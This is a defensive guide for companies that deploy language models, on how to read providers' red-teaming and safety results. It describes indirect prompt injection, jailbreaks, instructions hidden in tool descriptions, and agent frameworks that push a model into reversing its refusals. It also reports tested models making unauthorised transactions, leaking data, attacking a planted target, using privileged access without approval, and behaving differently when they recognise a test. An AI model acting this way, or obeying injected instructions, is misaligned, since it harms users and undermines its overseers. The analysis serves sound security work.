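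### A bank's questions about recruitment software

Punzi and colleagues, from three universities in Pisa, worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to identify what the builder of such a system would need to know. They first agreed on terminology and an example, a recruitment system that uses another company's language model without further training. The system extracts facts from CVs, compares them with the job description, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist. A person makes the final decision.

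Through repeated exchanges, the researchers and the bank's staff turned the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into a checklist of 94 items with 488 guiding questions. Each item has between one and 22 questions. One question is whether the builder has analysed the risks of using an outside model, including updates it cannot control. Another is which events at a third party could cause errors in the builder's own system.

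Finally, the team looked for questions that a builder could not answer without the model provider. The main gap is between the two annexes. Annex XI covers the training method, the main design choices and the reasons for them. This information would help a builder show that it complies, but only the authorities can demand it. Punzi and colleagues find that the Code of Practice leaves the gap largely open. They say the Code's form encourages providers to record details such as known limitations, but the Future of Life Institute's list of categories doesn't include these, so a deployer should request them by name.

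The paper's examples of evidence also show how much a builder can do alone. It can submit invented applicants who differ only in background and compare their scores, or remove facts from a CV one at a time to see which ones change the score. Neither test requires access to the model's internals. With an open model, the builder can also analyse which features influenced a score.

Punzi and colleagues leave user studies of the toolkit to future work, along with involving job applicants and civil society groups. Nobody has shown that a team using the 488 questions finds more problems than a team without them. The account of the gaps comes from an analysis of the Act and the Code, not from a record of requests that providers refused.

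### What US rules add

American law makes more documents available to deployers, but doesn't give private companies a general right to ask for more. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report with each new model on its intended uses, languages, types of output and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They can redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

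The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A deployer may learn from these reports that it can leave red-teaming for biological weapons risks to the provider, but it will probably learn nothing about whether the model invents clauses in a tenancy agreement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's law. Like that law, it concerns large developers and catastrophic harm, so a deployer is unlikely to learn much more from it about ordinary failures.

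In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which tells federal agencies what to require when they buy language models. The minimum includes the acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, including evaluations, and had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memorandum implements an executive order on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so it doesn't ensure that an agency receives results on prompt injection. A company that sells an application to an agency may have to get these documents from its own model provider, and should require them in its contract with that provider.

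### Why providers withhold detail

Providers have good reasons to keep some results private. An attack prompt that works on a model may work on many applications built on it, and a provider with thousands of customers can't expect them all to keep the prompt secret. Schnurr lists security vulnerabilities among the facts that may be too sensitive to give to customers directly.

Commercial secrecy is another reason. Source code, internal documents and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can be trade secrets, and Schnurr notes that suppliers may also regard performance figures as sensitive. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 of the article but omits paragraph 4, which covers written agreements. Schnurr relies instead on Recital 88, in the Act's preamble, which says that suppliers' duties to share information should not compromise trade secrets. He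 also notes that answering requests takes resources, and that too many vague requests would delay replies to legitimate ones.

These reasons are much weaker for the facts that a deployer needs most. A deployer needs the model version, the filters, the languages tested and the definition of success to decide whether a result applies to its application, but it can usually do without the attack prompts. Even a list of languages carries some risk, because an attacker who learns that nobody tested Polish could try Polish first. The provider can reduce that risk by sharing the list in confidence instead of withholding it.

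Schnurr suggests matching the method of sharing to the sensitivity of the information. Suppliers can publish general facts, and share performance figures and test procedures with individual customers under a non-disclosure agreement. For the most sensitive material, a trusted third party could check the records and report to the customer, or the supplier could go to a regulator. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for either option. The parties could arrange the third-party check by contract, but going to a regulator would need official guidance.

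Each method has a drawback for the deployer. A non-disclosure agreement is of little use if it prevents the deployer's outside testers from reading the results, so it should name them as permitted readers. It should also allow the deployer to warn its customers about a serious failure. If a third party reports only that the provider's testing was "adequate", that doesn't help a red team decide what to test, so the deployer should give the third party specific questions to answer, such as whether the tests included hostile attachments.

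### Questions to send the provider

A short letter that explains why the deployer needs each answer is harder to dismiss than a request for "all safety documentation". The deployer can leave out any question that the published documents already answer. It should send the letter to the company it has a contract with and, if that company is a platform, also to the model provider's documentation contact.

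**Test configuration**

1. Which dated version of the model did you test, and is it the version we receive?
2. Which filters, instructions and tools were active during the tests, and at what settings?
3. Which languages and types of input did the tests cover?
4. What counted as a successful attack, how many attempts did the attacker have, and who or what judged the results?

**Known failures**

5. Which failures did you know about and leave unfixed at release?
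6. Which attacks through documents, web pages or tools succeeded, and roughly how often?
7. Which risks relevant to our use did you not test?

**Changes**

8. What can you change without giving the model a new version name?
9. How long before a change will you tell us, and will the old version stay available?

**Permission to test**

10. May we and our contractors run adversarial tests on our account, and which kinds need your approval first?
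11. Who receives our reports of failures, and when will they reply?

A deployer asking about a specific warning, such as Microsoft's caution about GPT-5.4, should quote the warning and ask for the details it leaves out. "We did not test that" is a useful answer, because the deployer then knows it has to run the test itself.

### Contract terms to seek

A provider's answers to a deployer's letter describe the model as it was when the provider wrote them, but a contract can require the provider to keep them current. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model update can break the products built on it, and that downstream companies may be unable to reverse the effect without changing provider. The paper makes this argument theoretically and does not measure how often it happens, but giving advance notice of updates takes the provider little effort.

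| Subject | Term to propose | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Test configuration | The supplier states the version, filters, tools and languages for every safety result it gives the deployer | Treat results without these details as background, and run the tests again |
| Known failures | The supplier discloses serious unfixed failures relevant to the stated use, in confidence if necessary | Ask for a third party's answers to specific questions |
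| Notice of changes | The supplier gives at least 30 days' notice of changes to the model or default filters, with immediate notice after an urgent security fix | Fix the model version where the service allows it, and run a small set of tests regularly |
| Permission to test | The deployer and its named contractors may attack the application within agreed limits, and the supplier won't suspend the account for doing so | Get written approval for each round of tests |
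| Reports of failures | The supplier names a contact and replies within an agreed time | Use the public reporting channel and keep a dated copy |

The permission clause is necessary even if the provider has signed the Code of Practice. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and don't disrupt the service, endanger the public or mishandle sensitive data. But the promise is in the Code's provisions on independent external evaluators, so it may not cover a company that tests its own product.

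The European Commission's *Model Clauses for High-Risk AI* (2025) provide ready-made contract wording for public bodies that buy AI systems. They are a working document that the Commission says doesn't represent its official position, and they are separate from the model terms that the AI Office may publish. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* reports that there is also a version for systems that are not high-risk. According to JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, the clauses cover the supplier's transparency, risk management and audits, but leave out liability, intellectual property and payment. A private company can borrow from the clauses but will need its own terms on those subjects.

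A small customer on standard terms may not be able to change any of them. Punzi and colleagues note that model providers have far more bargaining power than the companies that build on their models. The letter is still worth sending, because it takes little effort and the deployer can ask the questions without negotiating a contract. The deployer records each answer in its extraction sheet, with the date and the name of the person who gave it. If no answer comes, the deployer plans its tests as if nobody had checked.

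## How to read a provider's red-teaming results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two results on how well Astra, the company's flagship model, resists indirect prompt injection. In one test, Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks. In the other, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time when they had 15 attempts. Both can be accurate because the tests were so different. OpenAI ran the first with its own automated attacker and averaged the results over individual queries. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran the second with a different set of attacks and counted the attackers as successful if any of the 15 attempts worked. A deployer that copied only the 99.79% into its extraction sheet might decide not to test for prompt injection.

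A reader can take any reported result apart with eight questions:

1. Which version of the model did the testers attack?
2. Which safeguards and instructions were active?
3. Who attacked, and with what access, skill and time?
4. How many attempts did the attacker have?
5. Which languages and tools did the test include?
6. Who or what judged success?
7. What does the percentage count?
8. What did the provider leave out?

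A provider's summary rarely contains the answers a deployer needs about red-teaming results. In its short safety overview, for example, OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and refers readers to the full card for details.

### Version, safeguards and instructions

Providers test several versions of a model before they release one. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access for outside testers, from an early snapshot without mitigations to the released product. Testing an early snapshot shows the provider what the model can do without them, but the findings may be obsolete by the time customers get the model. Only a test of the released product covers everything in production, including the enforcement of usage policies, and a system card published on release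 day can't include results from such a test.

The older models in a comparison may also have changed. OpenAI warns that its figures for them may come from later versions than the ones it launched. It also warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Scores for the new model can change after publication too. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark on 22 September, 19 days after the Astra card came out, because it had misconfigured the test.

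Safeguards can change a result more than a new model does. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Anthropic's next model, Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but describes the model as nearly immune only in Anthropic's own software. A deployer that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 can't assume a rate of zero until it finds out whether it gets the same protection.

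One card can also report tests run under different configurations, so the reader has to check the configuration for each result. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests (attempts to talk the model out of its refusals) without production safeguards, but switched on its protections for teenagers when it tested them. For the Gray Swan test, it used a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint".

Test results also depend on the instructions a model is given. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with e-mail, browsers and sales software, and gave them ambiguous tasks. Without further instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. When OpenAI added a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of leaking data barely changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with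 it). OpenAI describes the policy as the default for users. A deployer that writes its own instructions should check whether they include a similar policy, because the lower rates of unauthorised transactions depend on it.

### Who the attacker was

Automated attackers are cheap to run and can run continuously, but a model can learn to resist a particular attacker. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, in its internal injection tests. It also used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks as a result. Astra's training continued this approach.

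Training against GPT-Red may help explain why Astra's improvement looks so much larger in OpenAI's own test than in Gray Swan's. In OpenAI's test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. In Gray Swan's, it fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of about three. The tests also counted success differently, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, a deployer should give more weight to the outside test, because real attackers will not be using GPT-Red.

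A provider can reduce this problem with a *held-out* attacker, one it didn't use in training. OpenAI did so for half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks and for its longer, multi-turn jailbreak tests. OpenAI acknowledges that the fixed set also puts earlier GPT models at a disadvantage, because the attackers wrote the prompts to beat those models. A large improvement on this set therefore partly shows that the old attacks no longer work.

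Skill and time are harder to compare. Ahmad and colleagues note that as models become more robust, testers may need more effort to jailbreak them and more expertise to judge how dangerous an answer is. If a provider gives its testers two days with each new model, they may find fewer flaws each time, even if a determined attacker could still find serious ones in a month.

### Why the number of attempts matters

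Suppose each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 39% in 100 and 92% in 500. A rate that looks negligible for one e-mail may therefore be serious for an assistant that reads every message a stranger sends.

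Several published results cover more than one number of attempts, so a reader can compare them with the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a 2025 model. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan results for two newer Claude models. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

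| Model | One attempt | Reported for more attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Every reported figure is below the prediction, probably because a single-attempt rate averages over easy and hard cases. If an attack always works in five of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 95, its success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a thousand, because repetition only helps where the attack works some of the time. A provider can also lower the rate for repeated attempts by blocking an account after the first few failures.

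Real attackers can also do better than the formula predicts because they learn. They can see from blocked messages what the filter catches, and they can test new ideas on their own copy of the product before using them on a victim. If an attacker's first 50 attempts each have a 0.5% chance of success, and a better technique then raises that to 2% for the next 50, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 72%, compared with 39% if the rate had stayed at 0.5%. Attackers also share what works, so once one of them has found a reliable attack, the next may need only a single attempt.

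When a provider gives only a single-attempt rate, the formula therefore gives a rough upper limit on the chance of success for an attacker who keeps repeating old attacks, but not for one who adapts. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test comes closer to measuring adaptive attacks, since its attackers read Astra's answers and adjust their strategy. OpenAI counts the model as passing only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

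### Languages and tools

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on which tools the tester gives it. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, but a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. A single attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time in Gray Swan's test and 31.5% of the time in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards. A deployer should look for results from tests whose tools most resemble its own, and not average results from different tools.

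Languages are easier to overlook because providers often don't mention them. OpenAI's description of the Gray Swan test lists coding, computer use and tool use, but no languages, so the clinic in Kraków would have to write "not stated" in its sheet and test in Polish.

### The judge and the count

An automated judge's mistakes matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose that 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge flags 80% of those but also 1% of the failed attacks. The measured success rate will be about 1.8%, and more than half of the flagged successes will be false. A reader therefore needs to know how often the judge agreed with people, particularly on the cases it counted as successes.

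The judge also needs to examine the agent's actions. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction to forward a file can still give the user a normal summary, and a judge that reads only the summary would record the attack as failed. OpenAI says its tests of harmful requests to agents assess the model's actions as well as its final response.

A deployer also needs to know what the percentage measures. Some providers report how often the attack worked, and others how often the model resisted it. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic gave attack success rates. The denominator can also differ. A rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that worked, and a rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. If testers make ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeed once in each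 of three scenarios, the rate is 3% per attempt and 30% per scenario.

A scoring rule can reverse a ranking. HealthBench, the health benchmark in the Astra card, tends to reward longer answers, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. With the adjustment, Astra scores 58.3 and the older GPT-5.5 scores 56.5. Without it, GPT-5.5 leads, 58.4 to 56.9. OpenAI publishes both sets of scores and explains the adjustment, so readers can decide which suits their application.

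### What "no significant issues found" means

"No significant issues found" means little unless the provider also states how many people tested the model, for how long, with what expertise and methods, and what they would have considered significant. Two generalists who find nothing in an afternoon can truthfully report the same result as twenty specialists who find nothing in a month.

Anthropic says in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it hasn't found evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak", which leaves open how many less severe ones it found. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model card for its new flagship says the red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". A reader who doesn't know the thresholds can't tell how many failures Google was willing to accept.

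A count of zero is more informative, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. Even if the 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5 were a random sample of possible attacks, a true failure rate of 2.3% would produce no failures about one time in twenty. The scenarios aren't a random sample, and attackers don't choose their methods at random either.

In the Astra card, OpenAI is unusually explicit about the limits of a test result. It gave its models extremely difficult hacking exercises and hid an easier target in the software that ran the test. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, because the test covered only two planted services in an unusual kind of task. When OpenAI simulated using Astra for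 its own engineering work, the model still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI tells readers to consider its findings on this *evaluation awareness* when they interpret an absence of failures. Thezvi reports that evaluation awareness is much higher in Gemini 4 Argon, although its effect on the results is unclear. A deployer can reduce the problem in its own tests by using realistic documents and tasks.

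Ahmad and colleagues list what a developer might disclose about a red-teaming exercise: which versions of the model and system the testers attacked and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and focus areas, and selected examples that influenced decisions. They also warn that an exercise describes a system at one point in time. The listed details would answer several of the eight questions, but they don't include hours worked, the number of attempts or the attacks that failed. A provider could therefore disclose everything on the list without giving readers enough information to judge how much weight to put on "no significant issues found".

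### Three results from autumn 2026

The most useful figure on prompt injection in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is Gray Swan's estimate of an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across the harmful behaviours the attackers were trying to cause. It is the most useful because it comes from an outside company and OpenAI states many of the test conditions. The benchmark used 1,810 attacks selected from competitions in the first four months of 2026. Their hidden instructions aimed at harm such as data theft, destruction of data and unauthorised payments.

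A deployer can conclude that Astra resists these attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that some still work even with OpenAI's safeguards on. An application that reads outside material and can act on it therefore still needs an injection test. The results don't show that 8.5% of malicious e-mails will succeed, because that figure covers 15 attempts and a selected set of attacks. The attacks also date from months before Astra's release, so attackers who study Astra may do better.

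The deployer also can't directly compare the 8.5% with the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 within 15 attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI both used a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection, but for GPT-5.6 Sol Anthropic reports 20.0%, the figure Schneier quotes, and OpenAI reports 27.0%. The companies may have used different attacks, model versions or safeguards. The gap between Astra and Opus 5 is large enough to suggest that Opus 5 is harder to attack in this way, but the deployer shouldn't rely on the exact size of the gap.

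The summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 ranks the model against others on refusing harmful requests but doesn't give a rate. When Anthropic tested it as an agent for coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with legitimate security work and dual-use tasks. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

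The deployer can conclude that the model's own refusals offer less protection here than those of the other models Anthropic tested, so more depends on the safeguards around it. A company replacing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 in an agent should repeat its tests of malicious requests. It can't conclude that the finished agent will be more dangerous, because the production safeguards may block requests that the model accepts. The ranking also doesn't show whether the difference is one percentage point or thirty, so the deployer should look for the rates in the body of the card.

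A deployer should read the model's card as well as its announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection. In the card, Anthropic says only that the model did similarly or better on every injection test, then adds that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. A deployer needs to know which instructions before relying on the announcement.

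**Gemini 4 Argon.** Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that, in Google's tests, the model followed hidden instructions in web pages, code or e-mails in 0.7% of cases. The article doesn't state how many attempts the attackers had, which safeguards were on or what counted as a case. A deployer can conclude that Google tested for this attack and that some attempts worked, but can't rank Argon above Astra just because 0.7% is lower than 8.5%. If 0.7% were the success rate per attempt, the formula would give about a 10% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts.

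A deployer can look for the missing conditions in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is 217 pages long and includes sections on safeguards and independent external testing. Thezvi calls Argon's resistance to prompt injection "world class" but complains that many scores in the report are impossible to interpret. He also finds that Google switched between two older Gemini models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. A deployer upgrading from one of those models should check that the comparison for each risk is with the model it uses.

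### Proposals for standard reporting

Providers would be easier to compare if they all answered the same questions. Several groups of researchers have proposed what a report should contain, but their proposals respond to different problems.

| Proposal | What the provider would report | What a deployer would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | Versions and dates, categories of testing, testers' backgrounds, selected examples | The effort spent and the failure rates |
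| Chouldechova and colleagues | The definition of success, the mix of harmful goals, the attacker's conditions, the rule for combining attempts, the judge | An account of open-ended testing that produced no rate |
| Sinha and colleagues | A realistic attacker, agreed rules for the test, and weaknesses grouped into classes | A fixed format for results |

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams should adopt the methods of cybersecurity, where testers agree on formal rules of engagement and imitate a specific, realistic attacker. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported the planning stage before an engagement, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. They acknowledge the opposing view that AI differs too much from other software, and that borrowed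 rules would hold back a young field.

One useful proposal for deployers is that providers report a weakness nobody knows how to fix completely as a class, and list each specific attack separately within it, as security researchers already do for ordinary software. For example, a provider might report that it has fixed an attack that hides instructions in white text on a white page. If the report also places the attack in the class of indirect prompt injection, the deployer can see that the broader weakness remains and that the same instructions might still work in an image or a calendar invitation.

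When a provider publishes a percentage, a deployer should ask for the conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set out. The list from Ahmad and colleagues suits exploratory testing, where a percentage would be misleading. But these proposals are not binding on providers, and Ahmad and colleagues describe only what developers "might choose to disclose". If a provider will add only one detail to its report, a deployer should ask how much effort the testing took, including failed attempts.

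## Which prior results still hold for the application

A *prior result* is a test result that the provider, the platform or an outside evaluator reported before the deployer began its own testing. It *carries over* if it is still good evidence about the deployer's application. To check this, the deployer adds its own configuration next to the tested one on the extraction sheet and compares them on eight points: model version and settings, fine-tuning, system instructions, retrieved documents, tools and permissions, language, users and subject matter, and filters. Where the tested configuration is "not stated", the deployer counts that as a difference.

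Suppose a housing association builds an assistant that answers tenants' questions from a repairs handbook and books appointments. The provider's system card reports that the model refused 98% of harmful requests in English, with no documents or tools. The association uses the same model version, also in English, but has added a handbook and a booking tool, so it considers how each addition could affect the result. The model reads passages from the handbook before every answer, so the handbook could change which requests it refuses. If the card also reports that the model can write convincing scam e-mails, that finding still holds, because neither addition would remove that ability.

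### Model version and settings

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examines Qwen3, a family of open models with a "thinking" mode that users can switch on or off. Switching modes can change a model's safety even though its weights stay the same. A deployer that switches off thinking to save money should therefore check which mode the provider tested.

Newer models are safer on average, but a particular upgrade may not be. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covers 45 open models and 12,150 responses, and finds fewer safety violations among the larger and more recent ones. In Anthropic's own comparison, however, Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious agent requests less often than the older Opus 5.

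### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on ordinary data covering maths, code, medicine, law and general instructions. They measured refusals on seven benchmarks before and after training, and the model refused less often afterwards in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data they tried.

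The size of the drop in refusals was hard to predict. Training on maths never lowered a model's refusal rate by more than 5.6 percentage points. Training on code cut Llama-3.2-3B's average refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%, but training on the same code lowered Qwen3-4B's by only 0.3 points. Results also differed between benchmarks. After medical training, a larger Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests on one benchmark and 22.1% on another, so a deployer that ran only one of them could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which one it ran.

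Seth and colleagues work for Lexsi Labs, which offers commercial licences for the repair software their paper presents. They also ran each combination only once. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, show why a single run is weak evidence. They fine-tuned two small models on general instructions, repeated each run with five random seeds, and saved 150 versions in all. Harmful answers increased in every case, but the amount varied by seed. In the most extreme example, the same fine-tuning setup produced a model that fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another.

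To look for the cause, Fraser and colleagues also trained a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This model was much less harmful than one trained on answers written by people, which suggests that most of the damage comes from the new content rather than from training itself.

Other experiments are more reassuring. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on five datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe requests after each of five passes through the data. On the four datasets with checkable answers, harm generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended up about as harmful as they had started, and only the smallest model ended up worse on average. Seth and colleagues stopped after one pass, which may explain part of the disagreement,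 but Fraser and colleagues continued for five passes and saw no such recovery.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that some models they had trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that the automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A deployer that reads only the scores could mistake a broken model for a dangerous one.

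Models that developers have released for medical use don't have consistently higher or lower violation rates than their general-purpose counterparts either. The study of robotic health attendants compared 14 medical models with their counterparts. Seven had lower violation rates, and the average difference was not statistically significant. The UltraMedical models had lower rates, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher rates.

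Fine-tuning can also change results other than refusals. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), training on code increased stereotype bias under every standard method compared, and training on medical questions lowered truthfulness scores. In one other setting, fine-tuning improved the model's behaviour.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data had the same effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older hosted model. Newer hosted models may be less affected, but a deployer can't tell how much less by testing the model before fine-tuning. The deployer has to run the comparison on its own fine-tuned version, preferably with more than one benchmark.

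### Retrieved documents

Many applications use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which means they search a collection of documents and pass the most relevant passages to the model along with the user's question. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether trusted documents make the answers safer by putting 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with the paragraphs, and unsafe answers increased sharply.

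| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents did the most damage per question, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, and 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed safe documents. Sometimes the model used harmless text for a harmful purpose. For example, it used a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added material from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The housing association therefore can't rely on "answer only from the handbook" to keep its assistant safe.

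Llama-3-8B also gave unsafe answers in more risk categories with documents (all 16) than without them (seven). A provider's list of a model's weak areas may therefore be incomplete for an application that uses retrieval.

Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, but it was also bad at the task. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions and answered only 42.5% correctly. A tester who asks only harmful questions can't tell a careful model from one that fails to read its documents.

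A more recent experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), separates the possible causes by giving five small open models harmful questions with three kinds of Wikipedia article: one that contained the answer, others on the same topic that didn't, and random articles on safe subjects. All five models gave the most harmful answers when an article contained the answer. With articles that were merely on topic, three models returned to roughly their original rate or below, Phi-4 rose slightly, and Qwen-2.5-7B rose clearly. Random articles made every model safer, so longer input alone doesn't explain the problem. Whether safe documents lead to more harmful answers seems to depend on the model, so a deployer has to test the one it uses.

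Published attacks can also stop working. An and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts that worked on a model without retrieval often failed once the model was given retrieved documents. Adjusting the prompts to the documents made them more effective again. If a provider's old jailbreaks fail against the application, the deployer still knows little about how it would handle attackers who know what is in its document collection.

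### Tools and permissions

A model that refuses a request in a chat may carry it out when it controls a browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat. When the same model ran a browser agent, simply asking for the harmful action worked 74% of the time, and a combination of attacks always worked. In another experiment it describes, a web agent complied with 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the underlying model refused all of them when used without the agent.

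*Breaking the Code* (2025) shows one way that agent software can weaken a model's refusals. The researchers asked coding agents to write malicious programs, then put the requests directly to the underlying models, which were consistently more robust. After a refusal, the agent software automatically told the model to continue. The model then planned the task again and, without an attacker arguing with it, often reversed its decision by presenting the program as an educational demonstration. With GPT-4.1, compliance ranged from 33% to 41% across three agent frameworks, so the choice of framework made some difference. In *AgentHarm* (2024), an earlier benchmark, forcing models to use a tool also lowered refusal rates in most cases.

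Newer models resist many attacks better than these older ones, but the tools a model uses still matter. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment but not every attack through a graphical interface.

The task may matter as much as the model. *SafetyDrift* (2026) reports 182 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet. The agent committed a safety violation in 60% of data-handling tasks and all research communication tasks, but only 5% of code-debugging tasks. Another 19 runs with Claude Haiku gave almost the same pattern. Nineteen runs are too few to show that the task matters more than the model, especially as both models come from Anthropic. Still, a deployer should hesitate before applying a good result for a coding agent to one that handles customer records.

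Adding a tool can also give an attacker a new way into the application. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model reads each tool's description to learn what the tool does, and tends to trust what it reads. A tool's supplier can therefore hide instructions in the description. A provider can't have tested descriptions that someone else wrote after the model's release.

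### Instructions, filters and language

Changing the system instructions can affect one result without affecting another. For example, OpenAI's policy on asking for approval reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions but not its data leaks. A deployer that replaces the provider's default instructions should therefore rerun the tests that depended on them, and can't assume that if one rate improved, the others did too.

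For filters, the direction of the change is usually easier to guess. A deployer should expect weaker filters than the provider's to let more harmful material through, and stronger ones to let less through but also block more harmless requests. The size of the change is harder to guess, especially for a deployer that has only some of the provider's safeguards.

A different language can affect the model, the filter and the judge separately. The model may fail to recognise a harmful request in Polish, the filter may miss the harmful answer, and an automated judge may then record the answer as safe. The experiments on fine-tuning and retrieval don't show how likely this is, because Fraser and colleagues used only the English versions of their 440 unsafe requests and RAG-Safety-Bench is entirely in English. The clinic in Kraków should log the model's answers and the filter's decisions separately,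 so that its Polish-speaking testers can tell which part failed.

### Users and subject matter

A prior result may be irrelevant to an application even if the model hasn't changed. Seth and colleagues tested a model for assessing loans before and after fine-tuning it on 1,035 lending decisions. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 91.5% of generally harmful requests but only 8.3% of adversarial requests that would break fair-lending criteria. After fine-tuning, the rates were 87.5% and 0%. The share of responses that cited attributes such as sex or religion to justify a lending decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

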